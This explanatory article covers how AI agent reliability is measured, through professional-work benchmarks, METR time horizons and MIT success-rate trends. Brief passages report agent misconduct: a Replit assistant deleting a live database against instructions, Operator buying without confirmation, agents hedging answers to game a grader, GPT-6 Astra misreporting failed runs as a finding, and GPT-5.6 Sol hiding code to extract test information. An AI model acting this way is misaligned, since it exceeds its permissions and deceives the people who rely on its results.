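Rare disasters are even harder to test for. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A study of 191 tasks can show that an agent often charges the wrong fare, but it has little chance of catching a mistake that happens once in 10,000 bookings and gets the airline sued.

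The researchers argue that their metrics could have given warning of several public failures. In one, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told not to. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking the user to confirm. The researchers matched each failure to a metric afterwards and did not test those systems, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

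A firm needs to test an agent on the firm's own cases. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say they can't apply this definition to agents in general, because nobody can list everything an agent might be asked to do or agree on what counts as failure. A single employer is in a better position. An insurer, for example, knows roughly what mix of claims it receives, and it can test an agent on thousands of old claims with known outcomes. The insurer would learn more from the results than from any public benchmark, provided that the old decisions were right and next year's claims resemble last year's.

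A tester can look up which numbered benchmark tasks an agent gets wrong, but someone in an office has to notice when an ordinary-looking claim is of a type the agent can't handle.

Test results can also go out of date quickly. Suppliers update their models often, and even a small change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests regularly and assessing reliability before each update goes live. A firm that had watched an agent handle 119 cases without an error would need to run them again before an update.

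## Pass rates on paid professional work

Researchers write most of the tasks in repeated-run tests, so an agent's consistency on them is only indirect evidence about office jobs. Since autumn 2025, several groups have tested agents on work that people are paid to do, such as an animated advertisement, a company valuation or a quote for medical equipment. The best agents' latest scores range from about 16% to 82% across these tests. The same model can do very well on one test and badly on another, so much of that spread comes from differences in the work and in what counts as success.

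### Tasks, graders and rules for success

Test makers either collect finished projects or pay professionals to write new tasks. Finished projects had real clients and prices, but test makers have to get permission to use them and remove private information. New tasks can cover any occupation, though they may be tidier than real office work.

Programs, people or AI models can do the marking, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that carry out digital work. A program gives the same verdict every time but needs a correct result for comparison. An expert can judge a logo or a legal memo but is slow and expensive. An AI model is quick and cheap but may miss faults that an expert would see.

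The headline percentage can also mean different things. A win rate is the share of tasks on which graders prefer the agent's work to a professional's, and testers often include ties. A rubric score is the average share of the listed criteria that the work meets. A strict pass rate is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion, and it equals pass@1 when measured on a single attempt.

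### Compared with a professional

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) covers 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's deliverable for comparison. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

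For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled deliverables from the AI and a professional, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour. In autumn 2025, the experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, at least as good as the professional's on 47.6% of tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which compares three such tests.

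Parity on this measure is a little above 50%, because ties count in the agent's favour. If 14% of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers each win 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore well ahead of the professionals on these tasks. But a grader may prefer the agent's report even if a client couldn't use it, and two human graders agreed on which deliverable was better only 71% of the time.

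Models lost mostly because they did not fully follow the instructions. They also made errors visible at a glance. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its files carefully, including by viewing them as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already finished. Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, created it with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the two organisations gathered 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual jobs, and kept 240, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12, and the average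 price was about $630.

Three reviewers compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. Scale AI reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but when nearly every project fails, reviewers would often agree by chance. Two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

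When the benchmark launched in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that Fable 5's first score, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the American government had restricted access to the model before the test was complete. If it had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

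The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI grader that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human reviewers. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make a polished picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader that can't use the 3D software properly won't discover the model's flaws. A firm that lets one agent check another's work would run the same risk.

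### Every requirement at once

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce tests and data for AI developers, made APEX-Agents. The test covers three well-paid jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, people from firms such as Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Latham & Watkins spent five to ten days building each of 33 simulated projects, with all its files and software. They also wrote 480 tasks that use those files. An AI model marks each answer against a rubric, and the agent passes only if its answer meets every item.

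At launch in January 2026, the best agent passed 24% of the tasks on one attempt, and the best result with eight attempts was 40%. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led by September with 68.6% on one attempt. In late 2026, Mercor listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%.

The test changed during that time. In July, Mercor noticed that agents were giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. The grader checked only that the right answer was included, so hedging helped agents pass. A banker choosing between the mean and the median for a valuation usually couldn't submit both versions. Bennett and colleagues therefore gave hedged answers zero on the relevant rubric item, which lowered some older models' scores by more than 20% even though their instructions warned them. They also cut the test to 240 tasks and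 made sure each had a single answer the agent could find. These clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the rise from 24% to 82% overstates how much the models improved.

Many of the remaining failures happened because agents didn't look for information. The deciding detail was often in a colleague's message or an old spreadsheet, and an agent might find it in one run but not search for it in the next. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, though both performed much better when they searched. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent of the leading models, passed 56.3% of tasks in all four runs.

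Agents' Last Exam is the broadest of these tests. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) divided digital work into 55 fields and asked more than 250 experts for completed projects that had taken them days or weeks. This produced 1,490 tasks, about a tenth of them public. An agent might have to turn a company's annual filing into a structured table or lay out a circuit board. Programs do most of the marking by comparing the agent's files with a hidden correct version. Many tasks also have a condition that the work must meet to score any points. For example, an agent scores zero if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, however good the rest of the work is.

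In June 2026, the best combination of model and surrounding software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, got full credit on 24% of the public tasks. A later revision of the test has 122 public tasks. In late November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9%. A newer ranking on the page for the original version, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%. Snorkel AI, a data company, helps fund the test.

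Sun and colleagues also found that in about three quarters of the tasks Claude Opus 4.7 failed, it had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. Voting between repeated attempts would help little when an agent lacks such knowledge, for example of how an engineer sets up a simulation.

| Test | What counts as success | Best early score | Best later score |
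|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would accept the work as at least as good as a freelancer's | 2.5% (late 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | The work meets every rubric item | 24% (January 2026) | 82.4% (late 2026, revised tasks) |
| Agents' Last Exam | The work earns full credit | 24% (June 2026) | 47.5% (late 2026, revised tasks) |

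### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Most firms would rather know whether an agent can do their own staff's work than how it scores on a general test. Epoch AI has tested this twice. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that staff had done, mostly from his own job. He writes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* that he wanted tasks that would be fairly difficult for AI, including some that required long planning or taste. The agents failed all three, though he expected agents to succeed at them by the end of the decade.

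The larger trial in October tested six models on five categories of work, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. Hong and colleagues graded each task using a rubric of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model, and 65% means that the work met about two thirds of the criteria on average.

Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or learning from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

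Two of the failures show how much an error can matter even when most of the work is sound. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, which would have misled a reader who trusted the write-up, even though the experiment was otherwise sound. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

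The score of zero usable deliverables excludes a task that AI could already do. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch took that task out of the trial and now partly automates it in daily work. That modest standard is presumably enough because anyone can see at a glance whether a simple chart is right and ask for another, while finding the error in the pilot experiment meant going back through the setup. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as AI meets the full standard for each.

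### How a 65% average can leave nothing usable

A hypothetical example shows how an agent can earn a decent rubric score while producing almost no usable work. An agent writes ten monthly sales reports, and a manager marks each against ten criteria.

| Criterion | Reports that meet it |
|---|---|
| Correct file format | 10 |
| All requested sections present | 9 |
| Charts labelled properly | 9 |
| Figures match the source data | 8 |
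| Correct sales period | 7 |
| Totals agree across pages | 6 |
| Main finding correct | 5 |
| Unusual figures explained | 4 |
| Wording suitable for a client | 4 |
| Recommendation that follows from the data | 3 |

The reports earn 65 of the 100 available marks. Only three have a sound recommendation, so at most three can be perfect, and possibly none are. If each kind of fault occurs independently, only about one report in 150 will meet all ten criteria. The agent earns most of its marks on the items that are quickest for a person to fix, but the manager would have to redo the analysis to correct the main finding.

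An agent that wrote 65 perfect reports out of 100 and failed every criterion in the other 35 would have the same average. Results on Agents' Last Exam come closer to that pattern. On the easiest of the exam's three groups of tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 64.7% in June 2026, almost the same as the best result in Epoch's trial, and got full credit on 38.1% of the tasks. The marking explains part of the difference, because an agent that breaks one of a task's conditions scores zero on that task and must score higher on the others to reach the same average.

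The gap between the two measures remains even with better agents. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon had an average score of 77.4% on the revised version but a strict pass rate of 45.9%. An employer who saw only the average might expect three quarters of the agent's work to be usable, when more than half of it needed correction.

### Why the same model scores 71% and 2.5%

Scoring rules explain only part of the spread between tests. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 was at least as good as the professional on 71% of GDPval's tasks, while the best result for any version of it on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Both tests compare the model's work with a human deliverable and count a tie as success. The model had more time to reason on GDPval, but the main difference is in the type of work. GDPval mostly involves research and writing that produces text, spreadsheets and slides, whereas many Remote Labor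 Index projects require 3D models, videos or music.

Whether an agent can do a job by writing code or text, or has to look at a screen and operate a program, seems to matter more than how long the job takes a person. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took freelancers longer, unlike in METR's tests of software tasks. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving game. In Agents' Last Exam, a graphical program is the main tool for 34% of public tasks, yet agents mostly avoided such programs and wrote scripts instead.

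Differences can be just as large within a single profession. Mercor reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.7% on the banking tasks in APEX-Agents. Snorkel AI reports 7.9% for the same model on MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. Gemini 4 Argon's strict pass rate was 82.4% on APEX-Agents but only 40.2% on the revised Agents' Last Exam. About nine in ten tasks in the original APEX-Agents end in a written answer, and experts need only about two hours per task.

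These results are hard to combine into one estimate of how much office work AI can do. A consultancy that wants written answers from a folder of documents could reasonably use the 82%, while a design studio would learn more from the 16%.

### Chosen to be hard, and simplified

Low scores partly reflect how test makers choose tasks. Mercor's professionals used AI models to help make the original APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work. The hardest group in Agents' Last Exam consists of tasks on which most agents scored zero. Sun and colleagues report an average below 1% on that group, but this largely reflects the choice of tasks and doesn't mean that agents can do less than 1% of professional work.

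Other design choices make the tests easier than a job. GDPval gives the agent everything it needs in the request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking to clients. Xu and colleagues distinguish tasks that end on delivery from responsibilities that continue while colleagues approve the work or new events change it. All four tests stop at delivery, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could manage an account for a year. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean that workers delegate more tasks and spend more time checking, not that AI could replace them outright.

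The tests therefore have biases in both directions, and nobody has measured which is larger. They are more useful for comparing agents, or for tracking which kinds of work agents are getting better at, than for estimating the share of jobs at risk.

### Better tools and bigger budgets

A test can also underrate agents by giving them poor tools. The first agents on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and lacked most of the software they needed. Many professional programs, including Photoshop, don't run on the Linux computers the testers used, so the agents had to use free alternatives. APEX-Agents gave its agents 79 special-purpose tools but no web access. Many of the tools only wrapped programs that the models could probably have used better directly.

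By July 2026, the record on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 4.17% to 15.8%, through both a better model and a better setup. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The setup can't account for the whole rise, because GPT-5.5 had similar help and reached only 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about 4% after an earlier round of improvements that gave agents more software and time.

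The software a model runs in affects its pass rate on Agents' Last Exam too. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a rival coding tool. Firms can choose their software, so the higher result is more relevant for those that can afford that setup.

Cost matters more for some kinds of work than for others. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project on the Remote Labor Index. If it had spent the full amount on all 240 projects, each of its 38 successes would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of about $630. It spent less, because the testers set the limit high enough that most projects would not reach it. On the original Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1,340 for the whole public set and passed 38.2% of it. That is less than $25 for each success, on projects that had taken experts days or weeks.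 An employer would spend more than that to find out which 38% were right.

### Companies that sell the training data

The companies behind some of these tests also sell data to AI developers. Mercor licenses more than 50,000 tasks made by the same network of experts, so it benefits if developers believe that their models are weak at professional work and that expert data will improve them. Publishing a test's tasks and marking code lets outsiders check it, but also lets developers train on it.

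Training a model for a test can raise its score quickly. In June 2026, Mercor announced in a post listed on Backlist (2026) that a new training method had raised an older open-weight model's pass rate on APEX-Agents from 5% to 25%. Snorkel AI says developers regularly gather training data to improve on each well-defined benchmark. It considers this harmless if the tasks reflect real work, because an agent that has learned to pass them can do the work. This argument holds only if the skill carries over to tasks outside the test.

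Mercor's figures give some reason to doubt that scores on GDPval's public tasks fully reflect how well models do professional work. Mercor wrote a private extension of GDPval and compared five models' scores on it with their scores on the public tasks. Grok 4.6 dropped from 86.0% to 61.8% and Claude Opus 5 from 85.6% to 62.9%. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five but dropped less, from 78.6% to 65.3%, which gave it the highest private score.

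If Mercor had only made the tasks harder, the scores would have dropped but the models' order would probably have changed less. Some models may have learned more than others from the public tasks, which would explain the new order, though the extension may also favour different skills. Mercor has a commercial interest in the result because it sells private data of this kind. Agents' Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index reduce the risk of models learning from the test tasks by keeping most of them secret.

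### Scores that change within months

In June 2026, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI called reliability the key bottleneck for agents on the Remote Labor Index and did not expect rapid improvement, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (商傳媒, 2026). The record pass rate was then 4.17%, and it nearly quadrupled the next month.

"Reliability" here means little more than the success rate. She described agents that could do parts of a project but rarely all of it, which fits the large number of incomplete deliverables. But Scale AI's analysis of failures at launch found that poor quality was more common (45.6% of failures) than missing or unfinished parts (35.7%). Making an agent more consistent would not help if its drawings look childish, because it needs to draw better. Much of what the Remote Labor Index measures is therefore ordinary capability, which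 can improve quickly with a new model.

Because scores have risen so quickly, a low score is weak evidence that a type of work is safe from automation. But an agent that passes 82% of banking, consulting and legal tasks on one attempt still gets more than one in six wrong. By the earlier cost calculation, a firm could use it without a reviewer only where mistakes cost little.

### No pass mark for people

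Strict pass rates also lack a human baseline. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use one professional's deliverable as the standard, which a second professional with the same brief would sometimes fail to meet. APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam report how often agents meet every requirement, but not how often professionals do when given the same files, the same time and no chance to ask questions.

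People might score well below 100%, as the typing errors at the West African research sites suggest. Even careful experts may fail an item because they made a reasonable choice that the rubric's writer did not foresee. If professionals passed 70% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, the best agent's 47.5% would be much closer to their level than to a perfect score.

A firm can fill this gap for its own work by giving the same brief to an agent and several employees, removing the names from the results, and asking a manager which ones could go to the client unchanged.

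## Whether success improves gradually or in jumps

How quickly agents reach a firm's reliability threshold depends partly on how sharply their success rate falls as tasks get longer. If agents complete nearly every one-hour task and almost no ten-hour tasks, a model that can handle longer work will raise the success rate on a whole class of tasks from near zero to near 100%. If success is only slightly lower on ten-hour tasks, each new model will do a little better on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech call the first pattern a crashing wave and the second a rising tide. METR's results on software tasks resemble a crashing wave, while the MIT group's results on office tasks resemble a rising tide.

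### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures the length of most of its tasks by hiring professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimates the length of the rest. The professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

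METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is 1/4 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. A lower β flattens the curve and widens the gaps between these horizons.

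### Twelve hours, give or take a lot

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. In March 2026, Cotra put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but she soon considered that forecast much too conservative.

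The model's 80% horizon was much shorter, at a little over an hour. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't publish horizons at that level. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could change the estimate.

The curve is also sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR (2026) replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. This happened because the curve no longer had to stay flat to fit those failures. The 80% horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%, so METR's usual method may underestimate the length of tasks that models can complete reliably.

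The choice of tasks matters even more. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and leaving out the publicly available ones cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. For example, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal information about the tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software.

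The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be 2.3 times too long if the people timed were unusually slow, or 2.3 times too short if they were unusually fast.

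In November, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

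METR (2026) explains that a week-long horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for a week. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and answers a program can check.

### How fast a wave would arrive

METR's figures can be used to estimate how quickly success rates rise on tasks of a fixed length. METR originally reported that models' 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons. If horizons double every four months, they grow fivefold in about nine months. Agents would then complete 80% of the time, nine months from now, a task they complete half the time today. Going from 20% to 80% would take about a year and a half, and going from 50% to 99% about two and a half years.

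This change is fast for an employer, but not immediate. The 99% estimate also relies on the part of the curve that METR considers hardest to measure.

Progress on the chart may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily from 30 minutes upwards. A fairly small improvement in a model can therefore raise its time horizon from three minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, requires a much larger improvement.

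### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

The MIT study began with O\*NET, the American occupations database that Demirer and colleagues also used. GPT-4 selected the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a person's time. The researchers collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, with at most two examples per task, from nearly every type of occupation. Five of 41 models answered each example. People with experience of the work then gave more than 60,000 ratings and reported how long the tasks take.

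Each answer received a rating from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see it. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient, so the manager could use it without edits. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than that. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

The July 2026 version of the study gives this curve for minimally sufficient answers, where p is the chance of success and T is the human time in minutes:

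ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. The curve gives a success rate of 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. Starting from the average of 60%, making a task ten times longer lowers success by about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data, with all the models combined, and found a slope of −1.08 instead of −0.27, so the same increase in length would lower success from 60% to 34%. METR's curves for single models are steeper still, since an 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% horizon implies a slope of about −2.

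Slopes and success rates varied by occupation. Office and administrative support had a success rate of 63.9% and a slope of −0.14. Legal work had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, with no clear relationship between length and success.

Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length. On tasks that take people 1.5 hours, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the success rate on tasks of a given length would take nearly eight years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with a year and a half in METR's case.

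The study also reports that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than in METR's trend. But the curve is so flat that doubling the task length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a small improvement in the model greatly increases the task length at a given success rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

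### When the trend would reach a firm's threshold

Mertens and colleagues calculate that the failure rate halves every 2.19 to 2.76 years. Cutting the failure rate from 30% to 10% takes about 1.6 halvings (log₂ 3). The next table applies this calculation to several success rates, starting from 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The 93% and 97.5% rows are the thresholds from the earlier cost example.

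| Success rate needed | Halvings of the failure rate | Years from 2025-Q3 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.5 to 4.4 | 2029 to early 2030 |
| 93% ($1,000 per error) | 2.1 | 4.6 to 5.8 | 2030 to 2031 |
| 97.5% ($10,000 per error) | 3.6 | 7.9 to 9.9 | 2033 to 2035 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 11 to 14 | 2036 to 2039 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | 18 to 23 | 2043 to 2048 |

When an error cost only $100, the threshold in that example was 50%, which the best models had already passed in 2024. The firm could also use an agent with a reviewer once the agent reached 63% reliability, when an error cost $1,000. So for text tasks like those in the study, a lot of useful automation could come years before 99% reliability. Each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take another seven to nine years.

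These dates are extrapolated from models released up to 2025, and the halving time comes from the middle of the fitted curves. If the curves still held as failures became rare, the halving time would shorten to about two years, and success would reach 99% around 2036.

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will complete most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. For work as good as an average worker's, the range is 85% to 96%. They think nearly perfect success at that standard could come by 2035, with much more uncertainty. They describe their projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. A different curve could also give quite different dates for the high success rates that cautious employers care about, although one alternative they tried gave similar results.

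### The trend against 2026 results

By the MIT trend, the best models should now succeed on about 77% of three-hour tasks, and that rate should rise by 8 to 10 points a year. OpenAI's internal figures differ on both the success rate and its yearly rise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company estimated how often agents finished research work without anyone stepping in. The original report is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

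| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate was much lower than the MIT trend predicts, but it rose about four times as fast. Their failure rate was on course to halve in 14 to 17 months. If that pace continued for tasks of two to four hours, agents would reach 90% success in 2029, about when the MIT trend does, but 99% in about 2033, at least three years ahead of the trend. Two measurements seven months apart are a weak basis for such a forecast, especially as the tasks changed between them. Some of the improvement may also have come from OpenAI's researchers learning to choose work that suits agents, rather than from better models.

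OpenAI's figures show that success on its real research work also falls steeply as tasks get longer. In October, doubling a task's length lowered success by 11 points, compared with about two on the MIT curve and about 14 on a typical METR curve. In this respect, progress on OpenAI's research work looks more like a jump than a gradual rise.

Success also varied by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

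METR's extrapolated trend is a poor predictor of performance on the same work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses an index of model capability to estimate that the best model's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 26.7 hours by September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. These ratios are less certain because the 26.7 hours is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. But 12 minutes is still only about a sixth of the 80% horizon that METR measured for Opus 4.6, an older model, on METR's cleaner tasks.

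The MIT study similarly found that, through the third quarter of 2025, even the best models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less. The two studies reach different conclusions about how fast success falls on long tasks, but there is little evidence from real work that a firm needing even 80% reliability can leave agents alone with tasks that take hours.

Progress on work that requires judgement is harder to express as a rate. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had nevertheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.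 Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

### Why one curve is steeper than the other

The difference in subject matter probably doesn't explain the different slopes on its own. METR tests software, where bugs can build up from step to step, while the MIT study covers general office work, where a slightly weak paragraph may not spoil the rest of a memo. But the MIT study also includes computer and mathematical occupations, and their slope is only −0.29. If subject alone made the difference, that slope should be much closer to METR's −1.08.

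The difference more likely comes from the form of the work. METR's agents have to produce something that runs, often through a long series of actions, and the constant-hazard formula predicts that success at such work falls steeply as tasks get longer. In the MIT study, each model wrote a single answer of up to 700 words, with all the information it needed in the prompt. A task that takes an engineer two days might involve opening files, running tests and consulting colleagues, but the model did none of this. The answer to a long task could therefore be little harder to write than the answer to a short one. OpenAI's agents also do work with many steps, which may be why their success falls steeply even though their tasks aren't limited to METR's test problems.

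Grading may flatten the MIT curve further. METR's programs fail any result that doesn't meet the stated requirements, while a rater reading a plausible answer may overlook a mistake. Suppose agents really succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. If raters mistakenly accept 20% of the failed one-hour tasks and 45% of the failed ten-hour ones, the measured success rates will be 60% and 56%. A steep curve would then look almost flat, and the agents would look much more reliable than they are.

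Nobody has measured how often the MIT raters missed errors, so this is only a possibility. People can also be stricter than automatic tests. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when people assessed their software as a whole than when automatic tests did, since code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use.

Errors in the reported times also tend to flatten a curve, because they mix short tasks with long ones. The MIT raters estimated durations from memory, whereas METR timed people for most of its tasks. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, and they consider an error that large implausible. METR's own comparison of its researchers' estimates with measured times supports this, since the typical error was about a factor of two and 80% of estimates were within a factor of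 four.

Mertens and colleagues also tested whether METR's very short tasks made its curve steep, but removing them changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Most of the models behind the flat MIT curve had flat curves of their own, so its flatness did not come from combining strong and weak models.

Both results can therefore be right about the work they cover. A firm that wants short written answers to self-contained questions should expect gradual improvement. A firm that wants an agent to carry out a project in its own systems should expect success to depend much more on the project's length, and possibly to rise faster once agents can handle projects that long.

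### A smooth average can hide sudden changes

The 60% and 70% in the MIT study are average scores. Each model gave one answer to each example, so the study doesn't show whether the models are consistent, like Agent A, or fail at random, like Agent B. "Minimally sufficient" is also a low standard, since it includes work worse than an average employee's. Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that Mertens himself warned against treating the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

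When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average score would be 50%, and it would succeed four times in a row on about 35% of all the tasks. With the same average but a 50% chance on every task, it would succeed four times in a row on only about 6%.

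This mixture also affects what gradual progress means for a single firm. If every task switched from certain failure to certain success with some new model, but different tasks switched with different models, the average would rise smoothly for years even though each task became automatable all at once. The MIT researchers did not test the same tasks repeatedly on each successive model, so their data can't rule this out.

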